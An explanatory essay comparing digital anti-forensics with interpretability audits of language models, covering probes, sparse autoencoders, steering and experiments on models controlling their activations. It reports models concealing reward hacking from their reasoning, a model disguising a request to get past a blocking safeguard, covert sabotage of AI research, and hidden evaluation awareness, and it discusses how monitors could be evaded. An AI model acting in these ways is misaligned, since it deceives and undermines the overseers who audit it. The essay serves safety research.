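# What digital anti-forensics teaches about auditing AI models that may resist inspection

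## Digital forensics, anti-forensics and interpretability audits

Digital forensics is the practice of recovering, preserving, examining and reporting evidence held on computers. Police, courts, companies and security teams use it to work out what happened on a machine, when, and who was responsible. Anti-forensics is the deliberate attempt to make that evidence less available or less useful, for example by wiping a disk, hiding a file or forging a date. Research on anti-forensics took shape in the early 2000s, so forensic researchers have about twenty years of published work on people who want an examination to fail.

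Auditors of AI models may come to face a related problem. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude, converts text into long lists of numbers, computes with them, and converts the result back into text. An interpretability audit searches these internal numbers, as well as the model's outputs, for signs of hidden behaviours or aims. It works only as long as the numbers reflect what the model is doing reasonably accurately. If an accident, sabotage or the model itself made them misleading, the auditor would be in roughly the position of an examiner with a doctored hard drive.

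Hardly anyone has studied digital anti-forensics and AI models' resistance to inspection together. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026) reviewed anti-forensics research from 2004 to 2024 in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge") and found no paper in which an AI system was being examined.

### How a forensic examination proceeds

Digital forensics relies on the traces that computer use leaves behind, which are records of events that remain in the system whether or not anyone meant them as records. A phone stores the time and place along with a photo, and an operating system keeps spare copies of files and logs of its own activity. In *Digital Investigation Techniques*, Lyle, Guttman and colleagues (2022) reviewed the scientific basis of the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their first main point is that computers routinely store much more than they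 show to their users.

Descriptions of the forensic process differ mostly in how finely they divide it. NIST's 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques* describes four phases: collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Lyle and colleagues split the technical work into seven tasks, which makes it easier to see where something can go wrong.

The examiner first protects the original drive. Attaching a drive to a running computer can change it, because the operating system may open files as it starts up and alter their recorded access times. Examiners therefore connect the drive through a write blocker, a device that suppresses any command that might change the drive. A write blocker cannot stop changes that the drive makes by itself. Solid-state drives move data around to spread the wear, and may later reset deleted blocks to zeros.

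In the next step, acquisition, the examiner copies the data into an image file and works on the copy. For phones and working memory, however, write blocking is usually impossible, and the copying tool may have to be loaded into the memory it copies, which overwrites part of that memory.

The examiner computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short value calculated from the whole file, to be able to show later that the image has not changed. Changing one byte of the file typically changes about half the bits of the hash, and finding two different files with the same hash would take an infeasible amount of computation. A matching hash at trial is therefore strong evidence that the image is still the one the examiner made, but it doesn't show what happened to the drive before the examiner imaged it.

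Deleted material is often still there because most operating systems only mark a deleted file's space as free, and the contents stay until something overwrites them. An examiner can follow leftover index entries to the old contents, search the raw data for patterns that typically begin or end a certain type of file ("file carving"), or search databases for records that the software has marked as deleted but kept. Examiners need to interpret the results carefully, since a recovered photo may combine parts of two pictures, and a second-hand drive can hold incriminating files that have nothing to do with its present owner.

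Software then parses the raw image into folders, files and dates. Building a parser often means reverse engineering the layout of a file system and then checking the result. Faulty parsers mostly fail by omitting data. For example, the Windows file system NTFS can attach several streams of data to one file name, and an examiner whose tool displays only the main stream will miss the others. After parsing, the examiner extracts the relevant items, assembles them into an account of events, and writes a report that may also explain the choice of tools and procedures.

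Lyle and colleagues conclude that digital forensics rests on firm computer science and that examining a hard drive does not create information that wasn't already there. But they caution that if someone has altered the data to mislead, the alteration may be hard to detect, and finding it depends on the examiner's skill.

### What counts as anti-forensics

Two definitions of anti-forensics from 2006 are still used. Rogers, in *Anti-Forensics*, defined it as attempts to harm the existence, amount or quality of evidence from a crime scene, or to make its examination difficult or impossible. Harris (2006) wanted a definition that the whole field could share, and proposed "any attempts to compromise the availability or usefulness of evidence to the forensics process". According to Schneider and colleagues, Harris had found that one earlier definition left out the analysis of evidence and another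 ignored the forensic process altogether. Unlike Rogers's definition, Harris's doesn't mention a crime scene, and it covers evidence that survives intact but is no longer useful.

Harris also sorted the methods by what happens to the evidence. Someone can destroy it, hide it, eliminate its source so that it is never created, or counterfeit it. These call for different responses. Recovery techniques can undo some destruction but cannot recover a record that never existed, and an examiner eager to find evidence may accept a counterfeit as real.

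The more widely used scheme is the one by Rogers, which has four categories:

- Data hiding, which includes encryption and steganography (concealing a message inside an innocent-looking file).
- Artifact wiping, from utilities that clean single files to the physical destruction of a disk.
- Trail obfuscation, meaning misdirection: tampered logs, false addresses, planted misinformation.
- Attacks on the forensic process and its tools.

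On the last of these, Rogers warned that the more automated a tool is, the more open it is to attack, and that warning still holds. He advised examiners to understand what their tools are supposed to do and not to automate everything by default.

Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger (2016), in *Anti-forensics*, collected 308 tools from web searches and software repositories and sorted them by this scheme. They placed 153 under data hiding, 113 under artifact wiping, 38 under trail obfuscation and only 4 under attacks on forensic tools. They also refined the categories, adding, for example, "data contraception" (activity that leaves little or no trace to begin with) and attacks on the integrity of investigators.

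Conlan and colleagues' largest change was to add a fifth category, "possible indications of anti-digital forensic activity". It covers software and situations that are usually innocent but should prompt an examiner to look more closely, such as an encrypted virtual machine (a simulated computer stored as a single file, which its owner can later delete). The category also includes the installation files of known anti-forensic programs. To check how well examiners could recognise these files, the team computed hashes for 2,780 of them and looked them up in NIST's reference library of known software, which contained only 423 (about 15%).

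The 308 tools are ones that a member of the public could find and download, so they are not a representative sample of what offenders do. They include 127 encryption programs, and 33 of the 38 trail obfuscation tools are peer-to-peer networking software. Most people who install these two kinds of software are not trying to hinder an investigation.

### What the research has concentrated on

*Evidentiary Implications of Potential Security Weaknesses in Forensic Software* quotes Harris's 2006 remark that perpetrators seemed to be working harder to subvert forensics than academics were to strengthen it. Published research has since covered countermeasures more often than attacks. Schneider and colleagues narrowed 12,853 search results to 123 papers mainly about anti-forensics. Of these, 57 cover countermeasures, 36 cover attacks and 30 cover both.

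The larger number of countermeasure papers is weak evidence that defenders are ahead. Most of these papers are reactive, in that they detect traces of a known technique or respond to a published attack. Schneider and colleagues say it is unclear whether the surplus of countermeasures covers all the attacks. Software is publicly available for 15 of the 45 papers that developed it, so other researchers can test only a minority of the proposed defences as built.

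The work is also concentrated on data storage, which accounts for 48.1% of it. Images, audio and video account for another 12.4%, while only 6 papers concern memory and 4 concern malware. This makes the literature less useful for a comparison with neural networks, which resemble memory and malware more than they resemble disks. A disk is a passive store that an examiner can switch off and copy, whereas memory and malware involve a running system that may resist examination.

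*SoK*, a second systematisation by Okoye, Karim and colleagues, covers 197 studies from 2005 to 2024 and finds even fewer on memory, just 3. It uses the categories of Rogers and Conlan and adds one for attacks that depend on machine learning. Comparing the three counts shows how much they depend on what the counters were looking for.

| Category | Tools, Conlan and colleagues | Papers, Schneider and colleagues | Papers, Okoye and colleagues |
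|---|---|---|---|
| Data hiding | 153 | 29 | 72 |
| Artifact wiping | 113 | 19 | 68 |
| Trail obfuscation | 38 | 14 | 118 |
| Attacks on tools and process | 4 | 25 | 39 |

A paper can be counted in several rows. The two reviews' figures for trail obfuscation differ largely because Okoye and colleagues include fabricated data there, while Schneider and colleagues put falsification and manipulation in a separate category, which is their largest, with 42 papers. Both reviews find that falsified evidence now gets more attention than erased evidence, and Okoye and colleagues date 61.6% of all mentions of data fabrication to 2019 to 2024. They interpret this as a move from erasure towards deception, since a plausible false record arouses less suspicion than a missing one. The trend could partly reflect what researchers find interesting to publish, as academic papers are an indirect measure of what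 offenders do.

### What an interpretability audit examines

A language model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The model uses its weights and an input to compute its activations, the internal numbers mentioned above. An auditor with black-box access can only supply inputs and read outputs. White-box access also gives the auditor the weights and activations.

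*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, makes the case for looking inside a model. It describes an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing hidden objectives. Developers mostly test safety by checking whether a model ever behaves badly. But a model that can tell how its examiners will grade it might behave well for the wrong reasons, and then its good behaviour in the test is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

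Acquisition, the forensic term for collecting evidence, is easy for an auditor with full access to a model. The weights are files that the auditor can copy and hash, and the auditor can run the copy on any input to obtain the activations. Parsing the activations is harder because nobody designed their layout, and auditors have only a handful of tools for reading it. Engineers do design the layout of a file system, and someone who reverse-engineers it can check the result against files with known contents.

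The simplest method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes probes as linear or logistic regression models that learn the direction in which a concept lies. To train a probe to detect whether a statement is true, researchers run true and false statements through the model, record the activation vector *h* for each, and fit a direction *w* and an offset *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Probes take little compute, but each finds only the property that researchers have labeled. A probe's success also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

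Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They are based on the superposition hypothesis, a widely held view of how networks store concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that, under this hypothesis, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, … that can approximate any activation as a weighted sum, *h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, in which nearly all the weights *a* are zero. The few active directions are the features. An auditor interprets each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, but this can be difficult, and the collection may have gaps in unpredictable places.

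In activation steering, the auditor replaces a model's activations *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is a vector and *α* sets its strength, and observes how the output changes. This lets the auditor test cause and effect, which reading activations alone does not. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) applied the method to four decision-making tasks and found substantial bias that standard black-box testing often missed. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark built on models with hidden behaviours, divides its white-box tools into those that read activations and those that modify them to push a model towards revealing what it hides.

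In one example, Anthropic researchers both read a model's internal features and intervened on them. They had taught the model that reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training, favour recipes containing chocolate. The model then put chocolate into unsuitable dishes. Searching the training data for similar recipes turned up only recipes. A sparse autoencoder showed that features about reward-model biases were active alongside cooking features. By switching the bias features off and on, the researchers established that they were causing the model to add chocolate.

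The newest of the tools is the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which puts activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a short text. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation, giving *ĥ*. Training pushes both to make the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

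FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation and E an average over many examples. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in the activations did not survive the trip through language.

That objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The text stays readable because the verbalizer first learns to write summaries, and a penalty then keeps it from drifting too far from that starting point. Anthropic has found NLAs useful enough to include in audits before releasing models, but their texts sometimes contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that an auditor can catch false claims about the input by checking the input, but that claims about the model's reasoning are much harder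 to verify. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found ways to reduce the number of false claims. They also found that extended training can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks, which suggests that training an NLA to rebuild activations doesn't always make it more informative to an auditor.

### Three reasons a model may resist reading

A model can be hard to read because of how training works, without its developers intending it. The standard example is superposition, the hypothesis that training produces neurons that each take part in many unrelated concepts because they let the network represent more than it otherwise could.

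A person can also tamper with a model. Anthropic did so openly, for research, when it built the chocolate-loving model. Its staff taught the model about 52 fictional reward-model biases, trained it to exploit most of them, and separately trained it never to admit why. Researchers call this a model organism, meaning a model deliberately given a known hidden property so that they can score an audit. A dishonest employee or supplier could hide something in a model for worse reasons. Forensic terms apply directly to this kind of tampering, because the model is evidence, as a disk would be, and the suspect is the person who altered it.

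The remaining possibility is that the model does the concealing. Disk forensics has no real equivalent, because a disk cannot try to hide its contents. The nearest parallel is a computer whose operating system an intruder controls, so that the intruder determines what the system reports to the examiner. Some evidence points in this direction. When Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, cheated on a training task, NLA explanations indicated that it was internally considering how to avoid detection. But NLA explanations can be wrong, and considering how to hide conduct from a grader is still far short of reshaping activations to defeat an auditor.

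Schneider and colleagues separate anti-forensics from technical challenges by intent, a distinction that helps to keep these cases apart. A cloud provider that deletes old data to save money creates a technical challenge for investigators, while a hacker who runs a tool to delete logs is engaging in anti-forensics. Encryption can be either. It is a technical challenge when a phone applies it by default, but deniable encryption is anti-forensic because it exists to conceal that there is anything to find.

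Conlan and colleagues use a broader definition that includes tools nobody intended as anti-forensic. Their example is the iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino in 2015. The phone was encrypted and would wipe itself after several wrong passcodes, and they call these features built-in anti-forensic techniques. By the criterion of Schneider and colleagues, at least the default encryption was only a challenge. The broader view has some merit, because the FBI was locked out regardless of Apple's intent, and someone with something to hide can exploit a feature that was not meant to obstruct investigators.

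The narrower view seems more useful for auditing models, because intent affects how long a solution lasts. A solid-state drive works the same way after examiners learn to handle it, but an adaptive adversary knows the detection method and adjusts to it. If a sparse autoencoder can untangle ordinary superposition, that is progress on a technical challenge, but an auditor can infer little from it about how well the same tool would work against a person or model trying to defeat it.

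Intent is a strange thing to look for in a neural network. A workable substitute is to test whether the obstruction depends on the inspection. A drive that zeroes its deleted blocks automatically does so whether or not the police are coming, whereas a dead man's switch, one of Schneider and colleagues' examples, is triggered by the raid. Without first deciding whether models have intentions, an auditor can test whether information becomes harder to read when the model detects that it is being examined, or when it has learned which tool the auditor uses.

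One case remains hard to classify. Developers sometimes reward a model during training for passing a check, and training then favours whatever passes, which may include internal arrangements that the check misses. Inspection would then have shaped an obstruction, although nobody, perhaps not even the model, set out to hide anything. The obstruction arises like a technical challenge but behaves like anti-forensics, so an auditor would be wise to treat it as anti-forensics.

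### When a forensic method carries over

Auditors can better judge whether a forensic countermeasure will work on a neural network by identifying the assumption it depends on and checking whether that assumption holds for the network. Resemblance between the two fields is a poor guide to which methods will work.

Hashing assumes that someone recorded the hash when the data were in a state worth preserving, and that any later change matters. The second assumption holds well enough for model weights, which are files that should not change between the audit and the model's release. The first is weaker, because if the problem arose in training, before anyone computed a hash, the hash will match the compromised model. Looking up files in a library of known hashes also assumes that the suspicious file is an exact copy of one already listed. That assumption fails almost entirely for models, because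 two models with the same hidden behaviour need not share a single weight.

Recovering deleted files depends on the more specific assumption that deletion removes the pointer to a file but leaves its contents in place. A neural network has no index separate from its contents, so the assumption has no literal counterpart there, though it may have a loose one. Training that stops a model from showing a behaviour could leave much of the underlying mechanism intact or could break it up, and an auditor can find out which has happened only through experiments on models.

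## Evidence that models can change or conceal their internal representations

Auditors need anti-forensics only if something is likely to interfere with their inspections, and the candidate that most worries people is the model itself. Several different claims go under that heading, and the published evidence supports some of them much better than others. In descending order of support, they are:

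1. A model's activations change when someone tells it what to think about.
2. Training pressure can move or hide the signs of misconduct without any intent.
3. Models have acted to conceal misconduct in their outputs and in the records they leave.
4. A model has reshaped its own internals, on its own initiative, to defeat an audit.

### Telling a model what to think about

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran on nine of its Claude models. The researchers gave a model a sentence to write and told it to "think about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing. In the comparison condition, they told it not to think about the word. The model had to write the same sentence either way, so any difference between the conditions had to be internal.

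For each word the researchers had a vector *v*, which they took from the model's activations when it was about to talk about that word. They compared *v* with the activations *h* at each token (a word or piece of a word) of the written sentence, using cosine similarity:

cos(*h*, *v*) = *h*·*v* / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖).

This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline.

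Every model's activations matched the word's vector more closely than the baseline when the model was told to think about the word, and more closely than when it was told not to. In Claude Opus 4.1, promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling the model to think about it. The researchers also checked whether the word's appearance in a positive or negative phrase could explain the result. In some prompts, they remarked that the user does, or doesn't, often think about aquariums. In others, they offered a reward or punishment that depended on the user's thoughts instead of the model's. The gap between the positive and negative versions of these prompts was much smaller or absent.

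The instruction *not* to think about something is more relevant to concealment, and the models followed it poorly. In most of them, the forbidden word's representation stayed above the baseline, so telling a model not to think about aquariums left more of a trace than never mentioning them. Control also didn't consistently increase with capability. The earlier, weaker models typically showed a larger gap than the newer ones between being told to think about something and being told not to.

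The newer models did differ in whether the trace lasted to the final layer. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and the gap between the two conditions typically appeared in the second half of the stack. In the Claude 3 models, the word was still above the baseline in the final layer, as if the model were about to write it. In Opus 4.1, it had faded to the baseline by then and had effectively no influence on the output. An auditor could have found the trace by reading a layer two thirds of the way up the stack, but not by reading the text alone.

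The paper's curves for each layer and model show that these effects are in a consistent direction. But the experiment included no detector, so an auditor can't learn from it whether a shift of this size would change a detector's verdict. The mechanism may also be mundane. The researchers suspect that parts of the network carry earlier words forward to later positions even without the instruction, and that the instruction strengthens or weakens this. If so, "control" means that the model follows an instruction internally much as it follows instructions about what to write.

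### Whether a model can sense its own activations

A model that wanted to disguise its activations would do better if it could also check the result. The same paper tests this ability by steering the activations towards a concept, called concept injection, and asking the model what it notices. The model was told that this might happen, and the concept was injected in only some of the trials. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, at the best layer and strength. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. An answer counted as a detection only if it came before the concept had appeared in the model's own text, where the model could have read it.

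In a further test, the researchers injected a word while the model was reading an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models did both tasks well above chance across 50 pairs of sentences and words. But the Opus models did substantially worse when the words "Answer immediately" were removed from the prompt. The researchers call the result an existence proof and make no claim about how general the ability is.

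In the experiment most like forensic work on planted evidence, the researchers forced a model's reply to be a random word and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident. When the researchers inserted the word's vector into the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often said it had intended the word, and in the published examples it made up a reason for having said it. Inserting the vector after the reply had no similar effect, so the model seems to have consulted its earlier activations to judge whether it had intended the word. What a model tells an auditor about itself is therefore not independent of its internals, and anyone who can alter its activations can also alter what it says.

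This last ability peaked at a layer just over halfway up, and the other two at about two thirds. The researchers take this as a sign of several narrow mechanisms, and they found no evidence of a general faculty for self-inspection. They used only a few prompt wordings, and models don't encounter concept injection in training. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly finds that the ability depends heavily on context, for reasons that researchers don't yet fully understand. It cites a study in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could not detect the length of its own reasoning. Models missed four injections out of five under the best conditions, so self-inspection would be a poor way for a model to check how well it had disguised its internal representations.

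### Shifting the reading of a monitor

Anthropic's experiment tested whether the activations change at all. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can shift them along a particular direction, such as one that a probe measures. They borrowed from neurofeedback, in which a person sees a score computed from their own brain activity and learns to raise or lower it.

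The team used open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral conduct. They ran each sentence through the model, averaged the activations over its tokens to get *h̄*, and computed the score *h̄*·*w* for a chosen direction *w*. They gave each sentence one of two labels based on its score, then showed the model a series of labeled sentences without explaining the labels. One direction came from a probe for morality. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, ranked by how much of the variation each explains. Most of the principal components have no clear meaning.

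The model then had to do one of three things:

- Report: predict the label of a new sentence.
- Explicit control: write a sentence of its own whose activations match a given label.
- Implicit control: shift its activations towards a label while processing a sentence that the researchers had picked at random.

Implicit control is the stricter test because a model that chooses its own words can raise its morality score just by writing about something moral. A higher score in that case doesn't show that the model can directly control its internal representations.

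The researchers measured control by Cohen's *d*, the distance between the average scores for the two labels in units of their typical spread:

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / ½(*s*₁ + *s*₀),

where *m* is the mean score under each instruction and *s* its standard deviation. A *d* of 0 means that the instruction made no difference to the average score, and a *d* of 1 that it moved the average by one standard deviation.

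Under explicit control, the models could shift their scores on the morality direction, and more examples made the shifts larger. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, sometimes pushed its scores beyond their range in ordinary use. Implicit control showed a similar pattern, but the effect was much smaller and was close to zero in the early layers. Both kinds of control tended to be stronger in larger models and deeper layers, and both were stronger in Llama than in Qwen.

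A prompt to control activations along one direction also shifted them along others. Prompts aimed at other directions often controlled the highest-ranked principal components better than prompts aimed at those components. The models reported and controlled lower-ranked components less well. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the directions a model can report or control span a space with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space.

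They recommend that monitors concentrate on directions that models control less well. This is sensible but hard to follow, because the directions with a clear meaning, which auditors want to read, were the easiest to control. A probe for deception, for example, is useful because it tracks something people have a word for, so the direction it reads is probably among the easier ones for a model to control.

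Still, the model in these experiments had help that a model under audit would normally lack. It was explicitly told to imitate a label, and for many of the main results it also received 256 examples showing how the monitor would score sentences. But it had only one attempt at each task, and its weights never changed.

Anthropic's researchers raise another objection in their own paper. The prompts asked the model for text resembling the examples, so the shift in activations may be a by-product of preparing to write such text, even when the experimenters replaced what it wrote. They concede that their own experiment has a similar weakness, which they tried to reduce by making clear to the model that it didn't have to write about the word. The objection bears on whether models have a dedicated skill of self-control, but it matters less to an auditor, because a monitor's reading is just as misleading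 if a by-product lowered it.

### Training pressure without intent

Training changes a model's weights, whereas a prompt affects the model for one conversation. The clearest recent example comes from Google and concerns reward hacking, earning the reward for a task through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, the working-out that current models produce before they answer.

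According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

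The 61% is the fall in suspicious words, not in the number of shortcuts the model discussed openly. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number its reasoning never mentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On this rough calculation, most of the missing words disappeared from reasoning that still mentioned the shortcut somewhere. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the model's conduct got worse.

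For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that the pressure on the text caused the change, although it was one small run and not part of a production model. Because the result concerns written reasoning and not activations, we can't tell from it whether a shortcut that disappears from the text remains as easy to read internally.

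A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't target it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced earlier reward-hacking experiments with open models, using a standard penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting point. With that penalty, the model learned to hack while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One plausible explanation is that honest-looking reasoning was more familiar to the model and so incurred a smaller penalty. Researchers have also deliberately trained models against detectors, and Ji-An and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's reasoning models came to obscure their written reasoning.

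All of this can happen without the model intending to hide anything, and the resulting text can still mislead an investigator as effectively as a forged log. But the cause is easier to establish than a forger's motives, because a developer can find out which parts of the model's output influenced its reward, if someone kept the training configuration.

### Concealment in outputs and records

Developers have also reported models that hid what they had done while carrying out a task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's capabilities and risks, describes instances of the model covering up wrongdoing. In one episode, a safeguard stopped an early version of the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get past it by disguising its request. Another safeguard stopped that attempt.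 A different episode involved the change history of a code repository, where a colleague would first look to find out who changed what.

Anthropic's researchers examined the activations from these episodes and found that features they associate with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. They concluded that these early versions represented their actions as deceptive, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous about this. Such actions were very rare.

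How much this proves depends on what the features mean. A feature named for concealment could become active because the model is processing text about concealment, such as a safeguard's explanation of why it blocked something. The evidence of concealment is more convincing when combined with what the model did, since it acknowledged that the block was right and then made a disguised second attempt while these features were active.

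Anthropic has separately published transcripts in which models from several developers covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. The evidence in that case is mainly the model's actions, its written reasoning and comparisons with similar runs. Anthropic treats the written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

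Internal readings have exposed unstated beliefs as well as concealed actions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, NLAs revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They confirmed their findings with other methods. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 tied such a belief to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts.

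These incidents show that models sometimes conceal things. They are also fairly good news for interpretability audits, because in each case with internal readings, the activations contained something that the text lacked. However, there is a selection effect, because Anthropic could report only the cases it found, and a model that had also disguised its activations would have been less likely to appear in a system card. Forensic examiners have the same problem, since their casework consists of suspects who made mistakes.

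### Reshaping internals to defeat an audit

A model is an anti-forensic adversary in the full sense only if it acts without being told to, its internal representations change as a result, and its purpose is to get past an inspection. The evidence so far includes examples of each, but none of all three together.

| Evidence | Acted unprompted? | Internals changed? | Aimed to evade inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
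| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | No, it followed an instruction or incentive | Yes | No |
| Ji-An and colleagues | No, it had an instruction and labelled examples | Yes | No, though the morality direction stood in for a monitor |
| Google's training run | No, training pressure shaped the behaviour | Unknown, as the figures cover text | No sign of it |
| Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | No sign of disguise | Yes, in its actions |

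None of these cases involves a model that changed its own internals on its own initiative to defeat an audit. Ji-An and colleagues treat deliberate hiding of activations as something future models may do.

The experiments suggest some reasons why a model would find it difficult to hide its conduct from an auditor's tool. It would need to know roughly what the tool measures, and the models in the neurofeedback study learned this from labelled examples that no auditor would provide. It would need to change its activations along the measured direction without disturbing other directions the auditor might also be reading, and the models in that study had only imprecise control. It would also need to continue the conduct while suppressing its internal trace, and the Claude models were bad at suppressing even the representation of a word unrelated to their task.

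These difficulties may not last. The experiments gave the models no practice and used Claude Opus 4.1, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which newer models have since surpassed. Training can provide the missing feedback if developers reward a model, even indirectly, for how its internals look. Some relevant abilities also go unmeasured for a long time. Cheng points out that nobody knew at Gemini 3.1 Pro's release that it had unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, because the benchmark for this did not exist yet.

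A convincing demonstration would also be hard to recognise. Suppose a probe for deception gives a lower reading once a model learns that an audit is under way. Mentioning an audit changes the input and therefore the activations, so the reading could fall without any evasion. The auditor would need comparisons like those in Anthropic's experiment, such as prompts that mention an audit of another system. If the reading fell only when the model itself was the target, and its behaviour stayed the same, evasion would become a serious explanation. Even then, the auditor would have to rule out that training had rewarded the model for passing similar checks.

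### The UK AI Security Institute's assessment

In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a broader study, *Loss of Oversight*. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes, and identified more than twenty ways this could happen.

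They call white-box methods a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers are starting to use simple probes in some products, while auditors use more advanced techniques experimentally, and these aren't ready for most safety-critical purposes. This fits the evidence above, where internal readings filled gaps in the text but needed support from the model's behavior or from other methods.

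Taylor adds a personal view that today's oversight is "not great, not terrible". Overseers can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, and can usually find goals that researchers have hidden in a model, as long as the model is introspectively aware of them. Isolated backdoors and other hidden behaviours that the model is unaware of are much harder to find. So although introspection might one day help a model disguise its internals, it currently helps auditors find hidden goals. A model that is unaware of a hidden behaviour can't report it, and may leave less evidence for the auditor's tools to detect.

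The experts disagreed on several points that affect how much auditors will have to rely on internal evidence. The most important is whether new architectures will let models reason entirely in their internal states. If they do, auditors would lose the written reasoning, which AISI considers the most informative signal at present, and would depend much more on reading activations. The experts also disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that humans don't share. Such concepts would be a problem for any tool that relies on human labels or language, even if the model wasn't trying to hide anything.

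Other disagreements concern the alternatives to looking inside. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three:

- Whether watching what a model does, and blocking or undoing suspicious actions, will be enough to prevent harm. If it is, developers need less assurance about the model's internals before they release it.
- Whether honeypots, controlled scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, give meaningful evidence about how it would act elsewhere.
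- Whether a model that developers train to be honest about itself will stay honest outside training.

Two of the recommendations apply directly to the evidence on concealment. The first is that developers should keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training so that they remain an independent check. Google's run illustrates what can happen otherwise. Taylor also wants researchers to measure representational drift, meaning whether a model's internal concepts change during reinforcement learning and whether white-box tools then become harder to build. Such drift can occur without any attempt at concealment, so unless developers have measured how much of it ordinary training produces, they will have trouble distinguishing it from a model making itself harder to read.

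## Hidden, wiped and falsified disk evidence, and how examiners responded

Disk examiners also have to tell deliberate concealment from the constant changes that ordinary use makes. They have a large advantage because a file system records the same event in several places, mostly for reasons unrelated to investigations, and someone who alters one record often leaves the others unchanged.

### What a file system keeps about one file

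Suppose someone writes a letter on a Windows computer, saves it as letter.doc and deletes it a week later. On a drive with NTFS, the usual Windows file system, this can leave:

- The text of the letter, in one or more clusters, the fixed-size units in which NTFS allocates space.
- An entry in the Master File Table, the file system's index, with the file's name, location and eight timestamps.
- Numbered entries in a transaction log, which lets Windows redo or undo changes after a crash.
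- Entries in an optional change journal, which has less detail but usually reaches further back.
- Records elsewhere in Windows, such as a shortcut to the recently opened file and a note that the word processor ran.

The ERCIM News article *Timestamp patterns in Windows forensics* explains that NTFS keeps eight timestamps for each file, in two sets of four. Each set records the file's creation, modification, last access and last change to its index entry. Programs can easily change one set, but normally only the Windows kernel alters the other.

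Deleting the letter adds more entries to the log. Even after Windows reuses the space that held the text, the other records may show that the file existed.

### Hidden data

Someone who hides data leaves the evidence intact but puts it where an ordinary file listing doesn't show it. A common hiding place is slack space, which *Detection and Mitigation of Anti-Forensics Using Forensic Tools* (Hosgor, 2018) describes as the unused room left when a file doesn't fill its last cluster. Schneider and colleagues found that research on hiding data in file systems mostly concerns small amounts in rarely used structures. The one method they found for hiding entire partitions mainly defeated automated tools, and closer analysis could detect it.

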